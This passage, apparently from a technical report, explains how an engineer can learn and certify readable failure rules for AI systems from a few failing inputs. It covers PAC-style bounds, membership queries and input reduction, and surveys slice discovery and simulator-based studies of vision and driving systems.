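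Suppose the engineer's learner stops after picking eight emails, with a rule that fits the other 995. If she counts the possible sets of eight and divides δ among the possible sizes as Kover does, the error limit is about 5%. Paccagnan and colleagues use a sharper formula, but she would gain little because the Occam bound is already tight for a class as small as three-literal terms. The method is more useful for models such as neural networks, where counting the possible models gives a very weak bound.

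Compression also can't make up for a shortage of failures. The learner would probably put all three failing emails in the compression set, since a model that starts by predicting "pass" gets them wrong. No failures would then remain outside the set to test recall.

Describing a rule by reference to one of the emails can help an engineer who uses many automatic features. With 65,536 autoencoder units, there are about 47 trillion ways to require three units to be active, and the Occam bound on the overall error is 3.4%. But a rule that covers the failures can use only units that are active on each failing email. If about 200 units are active on one of these emails, the engineer can describe the rule by choosing that email from the 1,003 and then three of its 200 units, which gives about 1.3 billion possibilities. The bound falls to 2.4%, and certified precision with complete recall rises from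 8% to 11%.

### Assumptions that buy more

The engineer can get stronger guarantees from the same emails if she knows something about the rule or the inputs beforehand.

#### A smaller class

Suppose she asks the developers for 20 suspected conditions before anyone reads the failures, and one of them fits all 1,003 emails. Then ln(H/δ) is 6.0 instead of 17.1. With three failures, she can certify a precision of at least 33%, assuming complete recall. Without that assumption, she can certify a recall of at least 14%. Certifying a precision of 90%, again assuming complete recall, would take 54 failures instead of 154.

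She can keep the wider search by reserving half of δ for the single condition she finds most plausible and spreading the other half over all 1,293,600 three-literal terms. If the favorite fits, its certified precision is 45% and its certified recall is 29%. If a different three-literal rule fits, its certified precision is 14%, only slightly lower than without a favorite. But she has to choose the favorite before reading the failures, because otherwise she could assign the reserved half to whatever happened to fit.

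#### A true rule known to be in the class

If the engineer knows that the true rule is in her class and only one rule in the class fits, that rule is the true one. Its precision and recall are both 100%, provided her labels and tags are correct and the assistant fails every time the condition holds. If the rules are conjunctions and several fit, she can still get 100% precision by choosing the most specific one, but its recall may be very low, as in the experiments by Diochnos and Trafalis.

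This is a very strong assumption, and three failures can't confirm it. If a fifth of the assistant's failures have a second cause, all three of her failing emails will come from the first cause about half the time. She may then find that only one term explains everything she has seen, even though it misses a fifth of future failures.

#### Known feature frequencies

Diochnos and Trafalis also give exact formulas for conjunctions when the features are independent and each is true with probability λ. If the learned rule contains w wrong features and leaves out u true ones, then

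recall = λʷ and precision = λᵘ

If each feature is an independent coin flip, adding a wrong feature to a rule halves its recall, and omitting a correct one halves its precision. With tags that occur in 5% of emails, one such mistake lowers recall or precision far more. For example, if the true rule is "date AND time zone AND quoted message", the rule "date AND time zone" has 100% recall but only 5% precision.

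The features of real emails aren't independent, but the engineer can measure how often the whole rule fires. She doesn't need pass or fail labels for this, only the tags, so she can use a large number of unlabelled emails. Precision then follows from the identity

precision = recall × base rate / firing rate

Suppose the rule fires on 0.6% of 100,000 unlabelled emails and the base rate of failures is 0.3%. The rule then fires on twice as many emails as there are failures, so its precision can't be above 50%. If it catches every failure, its precision is exactly 50%, well above the 15% from the Occam bound. With the cautious base rate of 0.08%, a rule that catches every failure would have a precision of about 14%, compared with 5% from the Occam bound.

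## Testing a rule on new inputs

An engineer can usually run an AI system again on any input she likes. Learning theorists call such a run a membership query. The calendar engineer can use these queries to look for more failures. She can collect or write new emails that satisfy her rule and see whether the assistant gets the day wrong. She can also change one thing in a failing email to find out whether it matters. Her results apply only to the version of the assistant she tests.

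### Certifying precision with fresh inputs

Suppose "date AND time zone" matches 0.3% of emails. The engineer tags about 10,000 new emails to find 29 that match, and runs the assistant only on those. If the assistant fails on all 29, she can say with 95% confidence that the rule's precision is at least 90%, because a rule with lower precision would produce 29 failures in a row with probability below 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. 29 failures are enough because she chose the rule before seeing the new emails. Certifying 90% on the emails she searched to find the rule would have taken about 154.

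If she has five candidate rules and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, she can allow each rule a 1% chance of error instead of 5%. Each rule then needs 44 matching emails:

| Precision to certify | Failures in a row, one rule | Failures in a row, each of five rules |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |

Good rules often fail this test. A rule with a true precision of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 emails without a pass. The engineer can instead plan to test 46 emails and allow one pass, which also certifies 90% precision, but she has to choose that plan before testing. If she starts with 29 emails and extends the test to 46 if she sees one pass, a rule with exactly 90% precision has about a 7% chance of being certified.

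The certificate applies only to emails from the same source as the 29. If a language model wrote those, the 90% applies to emails that the model writes from the same prompt. The model might always put the date and the time zone in the same sentence, while real emails often have the time zone in a signature, where it causes no trouble.

The 29 emails also don't measure recall, because they all match the rule. To find failures the rule misses, the engineer has to run emails that don't match it. Suppose emails that match the rule and fail make up 0.3% of traffic. If 1,000 random non-matching emails all pass, then at most about 0.3% of non-matching emails fail, so recall is at least about 50%. Raising that lower bound to 90% takes about 9,000 non-matching emails, all passing.

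### Reducing a failing input to a term

With membership queries, the engineer can get a candidate term from a single failing email. She removes one feature and reruns the assistant. If it still fails, she leaves the feature out, and if it now gets the day right, she puts the feature back. She goes through the features once, so 100 features take at most 100 runs. Suppose the true rule is "date AND time zone" and the failing email has six features:

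| Run | Feature removed | Features left | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greeting | date, link, time zone, attachment, quoted message | fail | leave out |
| 2 | date | link, time zone, attachment, quoted message | pass | put back |
| 3 | link | date, time zone, attachment, quoted message | fail | leave out |
| 4 | time zone | date, attachment, quoted message | pass | put back |
| 5 | attachment | date, time zone, quoted message | fail | leave out |
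| 6 | quoted message | date, time zone | fail | leave out |

The third run shows that the video-call link doesn't matter, which ordinary traffic couldn't show if links and time zones always occurred together.

When few features matter, she can save runs by removing many at once. She uses binary search to find a feature that matters, which takes about 7 runs for 100 features. A two-literal term takes about 17 runs in total, including the checks that nothing else matters.

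Programmers have long used a similar method called delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt described in 2002. *When Does My Program Do This?* (Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues, 2020) calls it the earliest and simplest technique for reducing inputs. Delta debugging works on the text of the input instead of a list of features, and cuts until removing any single character would make the failure disappear. This produces a short failing input, not a rule, so if the text that remains is "3 May 10:00 CET", the engineer still has to find out whether the failure occurs with any time zone or only with CET.

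### Negated features and overlapping causes

Removing features from an email tests only the features it has. If the true rule is "quoted message AND NOT greeting", the method returns "quoted message", because it never adds a greeting.

Negation causes a worse problem when there are two causes. Suppose the true rule is

(date AND time zone) OR (quoted message AND NOT greeting)

and the failing email has all four features. It fails because of the date and the time zone. If the engineer removes the greeting first, the second term becomes true as well. She can then remove the date and the time zone without stopping the failure, and only the quoted message seems to matter. She ends up with "quoted message", which is neither of the true terms and also fires on emails that the assistant handles correctly.

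She can avoid this by starting every run from the original email and flipping one feature, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. This takes exactly 100 runs. For the email above, it gives "date AND time zone". *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) analyzes this method and calls a failing case "evident" if it satisfies only one term and no single flip makes that term false and another one true. For an evident case, a flip stops the failure exactly when the flipped feature belongs to that term.

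The method fails on an email that satisfies two unrelated terms. Each flip leaves at least one of them true, so no feature seems to matter, and the method returns an empty term, which matches every email. The learner in *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* removes such mistakes by discarding every term that matches a passing case in a second sample. If neither term contains a negation, removing features cumulatively returns one of the two terms, but the engineer needs another failing email to find the other.

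The guarantee for single flips requires at least one in n of the inputs that satisfy each term to be evident, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and the minimum share of evident inputs, three failures would include an evident one only 3% of the time. But without flips, the same learning problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers conjecture to be intractable. Queries that change up to n^0.99 features (95 out of 100) don't help with learning arbitrary DNF formulas, because any fast method that used them would imply a fast method without queries. That result concerns how difficulty grows with n over all possible distributions of inputs, so it doesn't rule out success on a particular set of emails.

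### Valiant's original model

In Valiant's 1984 model, the learner is given only failing cases, but it can query any input, however different from those cases. Its rule must raise no false alarms and miss few failures. Later work on PAC learning mostly dropped the queries, added passing cases and allowed both kinds of error. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) returned to the original model and gave the first exact account of which rule classes are learnable in it when the number of possible inputs is finite.

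Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of rules is learnable exactly when every set of failing cases that some rule in the class covers has a short certificate. A certificate is a series of runs, each of which can depend on earlier results, such that every rule in the class that agrees with the results fires on all the failing cases in the set. Its length must grow at most polynomially with the number of features, however many failing cases the set contains.

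Single terms meet this condition. Suppose 300 emails fail. The engineer picks one, then adds another only if it lacks a literal that all the emails picked so far share. The first email has 100 literals, and each added email removes at least one from the shared set, so she picks at most 101 emails. Any term that fires on all the picked emails can use only literals they share, and the remaining emails have those literals too. Running the assistant on the picked emails therefore certifies all 300.

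A learner can use the certificate directly by gathering failing cases, certifying them, and returning the rule that fires only where all the surviving rules fire. The true rule is one of the surviving rules, so the returned rule raises no false alarms. It also misses few new failures, because a short series of runs can have only a limited number of outcomes, which limits how many rules the learner could have returned.

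#### Between PAC and positive-only learning

Hanneke and colleagues show that Valiant's model is strictly between PAC learning and learning from failing cases alone. Some classes are learnable in the PAC sense but not in this model. One such class contains a rule that always fires and, for every possible email, a rule that fires on everything except that email. A PAC learner can return the rule that always fires unless its sample contains the exception. In Valiant's model, the learner's rule must never fire on the exception, and the learner can't find that one email among 2¹⁰⁰ by running them. k-DNF rules with no limit on the number of terms, which the engineer might want to use, aren't learnable in this model either, because a hundred single literals joined by "or" can fire on every email except one.

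Queries also make some classes of rules learnable that can't be learned from failing cases alone. One is weighted votes over numerical features, where the rule fires if a weighted sum of two or more features passes a threshold. With two features, each case is a point on a plane, and the rule fires on one side of a straight line. Hanneke and colleagues show that some triangle on the failing side of the line always contains all the failing points. If the system fails at the triangle's three corners, every point inside must fail too, so three runs can confirm any number of failures. The learner doesn't know which triangle to use, but it can test the candidates one by one. This result doesn't extend to yes/no features, because a weighted vote over those can fire on every input except one.

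These results concern the number of cases and runs, not computing time. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time and return a rule from the class, but Hanneke and colleagues dropped both requirements. A class can therefore be learnable in their sense even if nobody knows a practical way to learn it, or if the learned rule is too long to read.

### Learning the exact rule

Other query methods aim for a rule that is right on every input. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* gives the best known running time for k-term DNF. Besides membership queries, it uses equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a rule and receives either confirmation that it is exactly right or an input on which it is wrong. Nobody can answer equivalence queries for the calendar assistant. The engineer can only test the proposed rule on new emails, and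 it may take thousands of runs to find a failure the rule missed.

Blum and Rudich showed in 1992 how to handle overlapping causes with queries. They changed a failing input at random until it satisfied only one term, then used further runs to recover most of that term. The chance that a random attempt succeeds shrinks exponentially with the number of terms, k, so their running time includes a factor of 2^k. The 2025 method needs only an input whose remaining true terms are similar enough, which reduces the exponent from k to roughly the square root of k.

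That is the first improvement since 1992, but it makes little difference when there are only a few causes of failure, because 2 to the power k is only 16 for four terms. The 2025 method also learns a weighted vote over combinations of features, which the engineer would have to translate into something she can read, even if it matched the true rule exactly.

### Choosing the input that splits the surviving rules

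If several rules fit all her data, the engineer should test an email on which the rules disagree. The best choice is an email for which about half the rules predict a failure, because either result then eliminates about half of them.

With 3 failures and 1,000 passes, about 300,000 wrong rules, each a single eight-literal term, fitted the coin-flip version of the calendar data. Removing nearly all of them would have taken about 4,300 ordinary passes. If she could always choose an email on which half the surviving rules predict a failure, 19 runs would be enough. A random email is a poor choice, because nearly all the surviving rules predict that it will pass. Her failing emails share about 31 literals, and each surviving rule uses eight of them. If she flips two of the shared features in one failing email, roughly half of the rules still predict a failure.

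Flipping the 31 shared features one at a time would also identify the term, in 31 runs, so careful splitting saves only about 12 runs. The saving matters more when each run is expensive or a person has to judge every answer. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* (Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav, 2016) studies that situation. A common method picks any two rules that differ and asks about an input that separates them. They point out that this can need exponentially many questions where a linear number would do. Their program, SPEX, starts from the most specific conjunction and tries to drop one condition at a time, each time looking for an input that breaks only that condition.

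SPEX has the same weakness with overlapping causes as the reduction above. An input that breaks one condition may still fail because it satisfies a different term, and the learner then wrongly drops that condition.

### Learning, generating and relearning

Alhazen, the debugging tool that Kampmann and colleagues built, combines rule learning and new runs in a loop. It needs a grammar that describes the format of valid inputs. It uses the grammar to divide each input into parts and to compute features, such as which parts occur, how long they are and how large their numbers are. Then it repeats three steps:

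1. Learn a decision tree from all the inputs run so far.
2. For each path through the tree, generate inputs that meet the path's conditions and others that break some or all of them.
3. Run the program on the new inputs and add the results to the data.

In one Alhazen example, a calculator hangs on sqrt(-900) but works on sqrt(4). The first tree predicts a failure for any number of at most −445.5, a cutoff that separates the two inputs. Alhazen then generates inputs such as cos(-446.5), which pass, contrary to the tree's prediction. After 29 rounds, the tree predicts a failure when the function is a square root and the number is at most zero, which is the true condition.

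Kampmann and colleagues tested Alhazen on 25 bugs, most of them in command-line tools and JavaScript software. The final trees classified 92% of test inputs correctly. When Alhazen generated inputs that were supposed to fail, 68.5% of them did. For eight bugs every such input failed, and for three bugs none did. One of those three bugs occurs only when the input has an empty line and the search pattern matches an empty line, and the features couldn't express that relation.

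The 92% doesn't apply directly to rare failures, because half of the inputs in each test set were failures. The trees' precision on those sets averaged 95%. Together, the two figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so if only 0.3% of inputs were failures, precision would fall to about 5%. Most of the bugs also had dozens or hundreds of failing inputs to start from.

The case closest to the engineer's started with 6 failing and 6 passing inputs. A bug made the search tool grep fail on characters whose lower-case form takes fewer bytes than the upper-case form. The tree classified 84% of inputs correctly, but it included only one such character, a capital I with a dot, and two conditions on length that fitted every input so far by coincidence. Kampmann and colleagues expect more rounds would have removed those two conditions.

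The Debugging Book, an online textbook with a working version of Alhazen, tests it on a calculator whose code shows the true failure condition. The calculator fails on square roots of numbers from −42 to −12. Starting from one failing and one passing input and running for at most 20 rounds, Alhazen learned a slightly too wide range, from −42.7 to about −11.8. The tree also required the leading digit to be at most 4. That condition is redundant, because every number from 12 to 42 starts with a digit from 1 to 4, but an engineer who didn't know the code might waste time on it.

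Some failures depend on how two parts of an input compare, such as when a message's stated length is greater than its real length. *Semantic Debugging* (2023) describes Avicenna, a tool that learns such conditions and uses a constraint solver to generate inputs that test them.

#### Isolating a failing combination

Combinatorial testing uses the same idea with a simpler kind of rule. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Combinations in Combinatorial Testing using Test Augmentation and Classification* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2012) presents an approach that adds tests to those already run and classifies the results. The most basic form of isolation is to write new tests for the combinations that the passing tests haven't eliminated.

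In the calendar example, suppose a failing email has eight tags, each of which occurs independently in 5% of emails. The eight tags form 28 pairs. Each irrelevant pair has an 8% chance of never occurring in the 1,000 passing emails, so about two irrelevant pairs remain as candidates alongside the true one. The engineer then writes a plain email for each remaining pair, containing only those two tags, and finds the pair that causes the failure in about three runs.

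### When new inputs mislead

#### Features that can't change independently

An email that mentions a Thursday also mentions a weekday, so the engineer can't remove "weekday" and keep "Thursday". When a condition can't be broken alone, SPEX also breaks the conditions that conflict with the change. Here the engineer would remove the mention of Thursday, which breaks both conditions. If the assistant still fails, neither condition matters. If it passes, at least one does, and she can replace "Thursday" with "Wednesday" to find out whether any weekday is enough to cause the failure.

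Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues use a logic solver to find the smallest set of conflicting conditions, and prove that this minimizes the number of questions. The solver requires a description of how the features depend on each other. Nobody has written one for email, so the engineer should tag each edited email again. For example, deleting a time zone may also delete the only number in the text or bring the email under a length cutoff. Alhazen uses its grammar to discard some impossible combinations, and drops any others that it can't generate within two minutes.

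#### Inputs that nobody would send

Queries have had a poor reputation in machine learning since Baum and Lang published an experiment in 1992 that led many researchers to conclude that queries don't work in practice. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) recounts the experiment, in which the task was to tell two handwritten digits apart. People looked at blends of the two images and clicked on the one that seemed to lie at the edge of recognizability. The resulting classifier did worse than one that put the boundary halfway between the two original images. Bary argues that the task was to blame, because people don't naturally look for such a boundary, and that the algorithm made no use of additional ordinary examples.

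The calendar assistant will produce an entry for any text, but the engineer may not be able to judge the result. If she deletes the date from an email, there may be no right day to compare the entry with. She should record that result as unknown, because counting it as a pass would make "date" look like part of the cause of every failure. Learning theorists have studied models in which some answers are missing or wrong, and Bary traces this research to work by Angluin and Slonim in 1994.

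An edited email can also fail for a new reason. For example, an email cut down to "3 May 10:00 CET" no longer mentions a meeting, and the assistant may pick the wrong day because it has so little context. If the original entry was one day late, the engineer should check that the edited email also produces an entry one day late. Small changes to real emails reduce this risk, which motivated the study of local queries.

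#### Failures that don't repeat

If an email fails on only 30% of runs, it will pass 70% of the time after the engineer removes an irrelevant feature, and she will wrongly put the feature back. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5% for an email with 40 features, she has to see 19 passes in a row before putting a feature back. She can stop testing a feature as soon as she sees a failure, so if two features matter, the whole reduction takes about 165 runs on average instead of 40.

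Repeating the runs also creates the opposite risk, that she drops a feature the rule needs. If the assistant gets the day wrong on 1% of runs even without a time zone, there is a 17% chance that at least one of the 19 runs fails, and she would then drop "time zone" from the term. She can guard against this by comparing failure rates with and without the feature instead of stopping at the first failure.

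For the precision test, she needs to run each of the 29 matching emails only once. If all 29 runs fail, she has certified that a single run on a matching email from that source fails at least 90% of the time.

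## Failure rules for vision and control systems

Researchers have learned readable failure conditions for image classifiers, object detectors, driver-monitoring cameras and driving software. Most of them had hundreds of failures or planted the failures themselves, so their scores don't apply to an engineer who has only three. The most useful results for her come from simulators, where she can generate more failures like hers and then test a rule on new inputs.

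### Slices described by tags

A slice is a describable group of inputs on which a model does worse than it does overall, such as photos of foxes standing in dry grass. Slice discovery means searching for these groups automatically. A slice is a weaker finding than a rule that nearly always predicts failure, because the model may still get many of the inputs in the slice right.

Many methods turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, look for clusters of errors among the embeddings, and then look for words to describe each cluster. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) found that images with similar embeddings often have little in common that a person could name. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labeled attributes, the embeddings of two faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than those of a random pair 34% of the time. A cluster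 may therefore have no short description that fits it.

PRIME starts with the words instead. A tagging model lists what it detects in each image, such as "grass" or "black", which gives about 100 common tags per class. The program then tries every combination of up to four tags, or about 4.1 million combinations for 100 tags. In the main run, it kept a combination if it met three conditions:

- At least 30 images had all the tags.
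- The classifier's accuracy on those images was at least 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.
- Removing any tag raised accuracy by a set margin, usually 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

The result is a term without negations. On 88,400 images in 17 animal classes, the search found 132 such terms in under five minutes. One term for apes was "hang AND branch AND black", and accuracy fell from 86% to 42% on images matching it.

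The search doesn't correct for the number of combinations it tries, so the important test is on images it never used. On those images, the classifier misclassified 59% of apes with all three tags, compared with 44 to 45% of those with two of the tags and 27 to 31% of those with one. Across all the three-tag terms in this dataset, accuracy on new images fell by 27 points on average. If the search that produced these terms also required a drop of 30 points, some of the drop it found was due to chance.

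The ape term has a precision of 59% as a failure rule. Rezaei and colleagues focused on whether the terms generalized to new images and said less about recall. The tags can also be misleading, because "white" may describe the background instead of the animal.

PRIME doesn't work with a handful of failures. For apes, a group must have at least 30 images and an accuracy at least 30 points below that of the class, so every group contains at least 14 errors. An engineer with three failures would have to lower that minimum, and many of the 4.1 million combinations could then fit the failures by chance.

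### Concepts inside the model

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, explain errors through the model's own intermediate predictions. Their method needs a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. An engineer can change one concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes. CB-SLICE uses this in three steps:

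1. For each class, it takes the misclassified validation images and finds the concepts that most affect the predicted class.
2. It clusters the misclassified images by their predicted values for these concepts. The clustering favors groups whose members also share the same true values.
3. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it, and records whether the model predicts each one as present or absent.

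Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known problem groups. In Waterbirds, the groups were land birds over water and water birds over land. In CelebA, they were blond men and women with heavy makeup, and in MetaShift, cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The researchers planted failures in MNIST-Sum, in which the model adds two handwritten digits. For example, they colored 90% of the pairs of ones red, so the model saw few uncolored pairs of ones.

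The table gives results for models trained in two stages, concepts first. "Top ten" is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, and "whole cluster" is the same share for all its images. For each measure, the table compares these results with the best of five other methods.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | Best other method, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster | Best other method, whole cluster |
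|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 70% | 25% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 66% | 51% |
| MetaShift | 82% | 83% | 76% | 69% |
| MNIST-Sum | 95% | 50% | 90% | 56% |

The descriptions can suggest a repair. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for land birds near lakes. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, as were nearly all of those with a lake in the background, so the model classified these land birds as water birds. The engineer would need to improve the size prediction. In other clusters, the model predicted every concept correctly, but the combination was too rare in the training data, as with blond men without big noses. The natural remedy would be to add training examples of that combination.

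These scores don't measure the precision of a failure rule, because CB-SLICE clusters only the errors and its descriptions may also fit many images that the model gets right. For example, the model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. To get a rule, an engineer would have to join the concepts into a term and count the passing images that satisfy it. She would also need concept labels, a model of this type and enough errors to form clusters, and three errors are too few.

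### Failures that depend on spatial relations

Whether an object detector finds every object in an image often depends on how the objects are arranged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that separate tags can't express these arrangements. Suppose a detector misses bicycles that are partly behind a person. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" also fit a person behind a bicycle, or a bicycle behind a car with a person standing elsewhere. In another of their examples, a dumpster looks like a truck, and the tags "dumpster" and "truck" don't express that resemblance.

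GH-ESD uses whole sentences instead. A language model writes some from a description of the task and others from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each sentence fits each object or error region, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a sentence if errors become more common as the score rises.

To build a benchmark, three computer-vision researchers examined the errors of several models on about 12,000 images. They wrote 21 descriptions of detection failures and 21 of segmentation failures (errors in tracing an object's outline). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. If an error fitted none of them, the researchers replaced it with the correct answer. This makes the benchmark easier than real data, where some errors have no good description.

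On the detection failures, 73% of the ten images that best matched each GH-ESD description were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, a method based on tags. GH-ESD's 102 sentences covered 90% of the researchers' failure groups, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. Of the sentences, 74% matched a group, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's sentences and judged the matches, which may have favored GH-ESD.

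GH-ESD's default test for a trend would be risky with few failures. It sorts the objects by match score, fits a straight line in each of many overlapping windows, and accepts the sentence if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In a window of five objects with scores 0.01 apart, a single error on the highest-scoring object gives a slope of 20. An alternative test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, is safer. It did about as well on the benchmark, and its performance stayed stable after a correction for the number of sentences tested.

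An engineer can accept the objection about tags and still use short rules. A sentence such as "a person partly hides the bicycle" can be a single yes/no feature, with a vision-language model giving the answer for each object. A list of such sentences is also a small rule class. With three failures and 102 sentences written before anyone looked at the failures, the calculation from the section on error bounds certifies a precision of 28% if recall is complete, compared with 15% for a search over three-literal terms. The sentences written from the task description alone scored 62% on the benchmark, so a language model can suggest useful conditions without seeing any failures.

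### Rules over simulator settings

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) learned rules from far fewer cases. It studied three neural networks for cameras that monitor drivers. Two classify the direction of the head, and one locates 27 points on the face. Each network failed on roughly 200 to 245 real photos. An earlier program had grouped these failures into 31 clusters, averaging about 20 photos each, based on which parts of the network influenced the output.

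Real photos don't come with exact head angles or lamp positions, but simulated faces do. Fahmy and colleagues' program, SEDE, therefore recreates each cluster in a simulator with 13 or 23 settings:

1. It searches for settings that produce up to 25 varied faces that the network processes like the photos in the cluster.
2. It adjusts these faces until the network fails on them.
3. It adjusts each failing face until the network gets it right, which gives a set of near misses.
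4. A rule learner called PART finds conditions on the settings that separate the failing faces from the near misses.

Near misses can cause PART to leave out a condition that matters. If a network fails when a driver looks up and to the side, the driver in a near miss may also be looking up, and PART will then omit that condition. SEDE therefore adds the range of every setting that PART didn't use, from its lowest to its highest value among the failing faces. Like the most specific conjunction, the resulting rule can keep conditions that the failures share only by accident, and it can mention every setting in the simulator. This detail lets a computer generate matching images but makes the rule hard for a person to read.

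For each of 26 rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new faces that satisfied it. This is the test an engineer would want, because it measures precision directly. The averages below are calculated from their results for each rule:

| Network | Rules | Failures among random faces | Average failures among matching faces | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simple simulator | 7 | 13% | 50% | 20–94% |
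| Head direction, detailed simulator | 10 | 15% | 51% | 33–66% |
| Points on the face | 9 | 57% | 74% | 61–98% |

For all but one of the rules, the networks failed significantly more often on matching faces than on random faces, but only two rules had a precision above 90%. For the third network, the rules added little because it already failed on most random faces.

Tests on simulated faces can't show whether a rule also describes real failures, but retraining offers some evidence. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks on images that matched the rules, accuracy on real photos rose by 4.5, 18.7 and 6.1 points, in the order of the table. Adding the same number of random simulated faces changed it by −7.3, +4.5 and −2.7 points. They chose the best of three training runs by accuracy on the test photos, which inflates the results for both methods. For head direction, the test photos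 were also all of one person.

SEDE produced no rule for five of the 31 clusters. For four of them, it couldn't generate faces close enough to the photos. For the fifth, it couldn't make the network fail, possibly because the real cause was jewelry, which the simulator can't draw.

Of the image studies, this one is the most relevant to learning from a handful of failures. Each rule came from at most 25 failing and 25 passing faces, and one central photo and the size of its cluster guide the search for new faces, so an engineer could try the method with only a few real failures. She would also need a simulator and time to run it, since the three searches together took an average of 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 with the detailed one.

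### Driving software

A short rule can describe the simulator instead of the system being tested. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that DAVE-2, a network that steers a car, sometimes moved into the left lane when a road segment shorter than 15 meters came before a left turn. This rule is readable and has only two literals, but it held only in the BeamNG simulator, and the car stayed in its lane in the others. An engineer who finds such a rule should rerun the matching scenes in a second simulator before trying to fix the steering.

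Rules with numerical cutoffs also need to be checked for plausibility. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) randomly altered safe test drives of Apollo, a driving system, and recorded which encounters with other cars then led to failures. It described each encounter by its shortest time to collision, its distance and its relative speed, and trained a classifier for each scenario. Failures rarely came from one extreme value. In one scenario, they plausibly occurred within 3.29 meters at a relative speed above zero. In another, they occurred with more than 150 meters between the cars and a time to collision above 1,482 seconds, or about 25 minutes. Such a distant collision is an unlikely cause, so the condition may be a proxy for something the three features don't record.

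Some descriptions predict failures well without being readable. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses principal component analysis to extract the main pattern in the disturbances that caused 300 drives to fail. When the researchers replayed this pattern in other scenarios where a car cuts in, all 100 runs ended in a collision. If the runs were independent, the failure rate in those scenarios is at least 97% with 95% confidence. However, four of the nine collisions that the researchers examined were unavoidable, so a collision isn't always the software's fault.

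Logical rules can help determine which collisions count as valid failures. *Dynasto* (2026) does this with signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measurements over time, which it also uses to identify the events leading up to each failure. It then removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining failures by how they unfolded. *ScenicRules* (2026) classifies each failure by the combination of driving rules that the car broke. In one example, a car failed to yield and hit another, while a different car in the same situation swerved out of its lane to avoid the collision. These formulas describe what went wrong, not which inputs cause it, but they give engineers better labels, which help them avoid counting one failure several times and give them a reason to look for separate terms when two failures unfold differently.

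*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a single failing drive. A language model reads the scene, the outcome and the logs, then lists possible causes, its uncertainties and the conditions that new versions of the scene should preserve. For a collision, one such condition might be another car placed on the vehicle's route. The program then checks the explanation by running new scenes in the simulator. The initial list is a guess, because one failure isn't enough to show statistically which conditions matter, but each new scene tests it. If a condition is chosen before the runs, 29 failures in a row would certify a precision of 90% for scenes from the same generator.

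### Several disturbances at once

An image model may cope with blur and with low light but fail when both occur together. A natural rule for this failure would be "blur at level 3 or above AND brightness at level 2 or below". Testing every combination takes many more runs with each added disturbance. Three disturbances at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, and four give 1,296.

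Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of levels for any two disturbances at least once. For three disturbances with levels 0 to 5, 36 tests are enough. The tester runs every pair of levels for the first two disturbances and sets the third to their sum, subtracting 6 if the sum is above 5. If some pair of levels always causes failures, at least one test will fail. But the tester doesn't learn how the model behaves on the other 180 combinations.

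*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) predicts those results instead. Its program runs every test with one or two disturbances and estimates accuracy for the rest. With three disturbances, it runs the 15 tests that use one and the 75 that use two, then predicts accuracy for the 125 that use all three. A user can then ask about a condition such as "low blur, high brightness and medium zoom" and get an estimated accuracy. Subtracting that from 100% gives the condition's estimated precision as a failure rule.

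The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy under several disturbances at once is to multiply its accuracies under each one. If a model gets 90% of images right under one disturbance, 80% under a second and 70% under a third, and the disturbances act independently, the predicted accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A chi-squared test checks whether the measured results for pairs of disturbances agree with such products. The formula works only if the model is nearly perfect on undisturbed images. A model that gets 90% of undisturbed images right and isn't affected by any disturbance would still get 90% right under all three, but the formula gives 73%.

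When disturbances interact, TestifAI trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results with one and two disturbances. On five image and language tasks, it estimated average accuracy under three or four disturbances with an error of less than 7%, and it ran the model 60 to 80% fewer times than full testing would.

That is accurate enough to find conditions that cause widespread failure, but not those that cause rare failures. An error of several percentage points would hide a failure rate of 0.3%, and an average over many combinations can look right even when individual estimates are wrong. The method also can't predict a failure that requires three disturbances at once. If a model fails only when an image is blurred, dark and tilted, every test with one or two disturbances passes, so the random forest has no failures to learn from.

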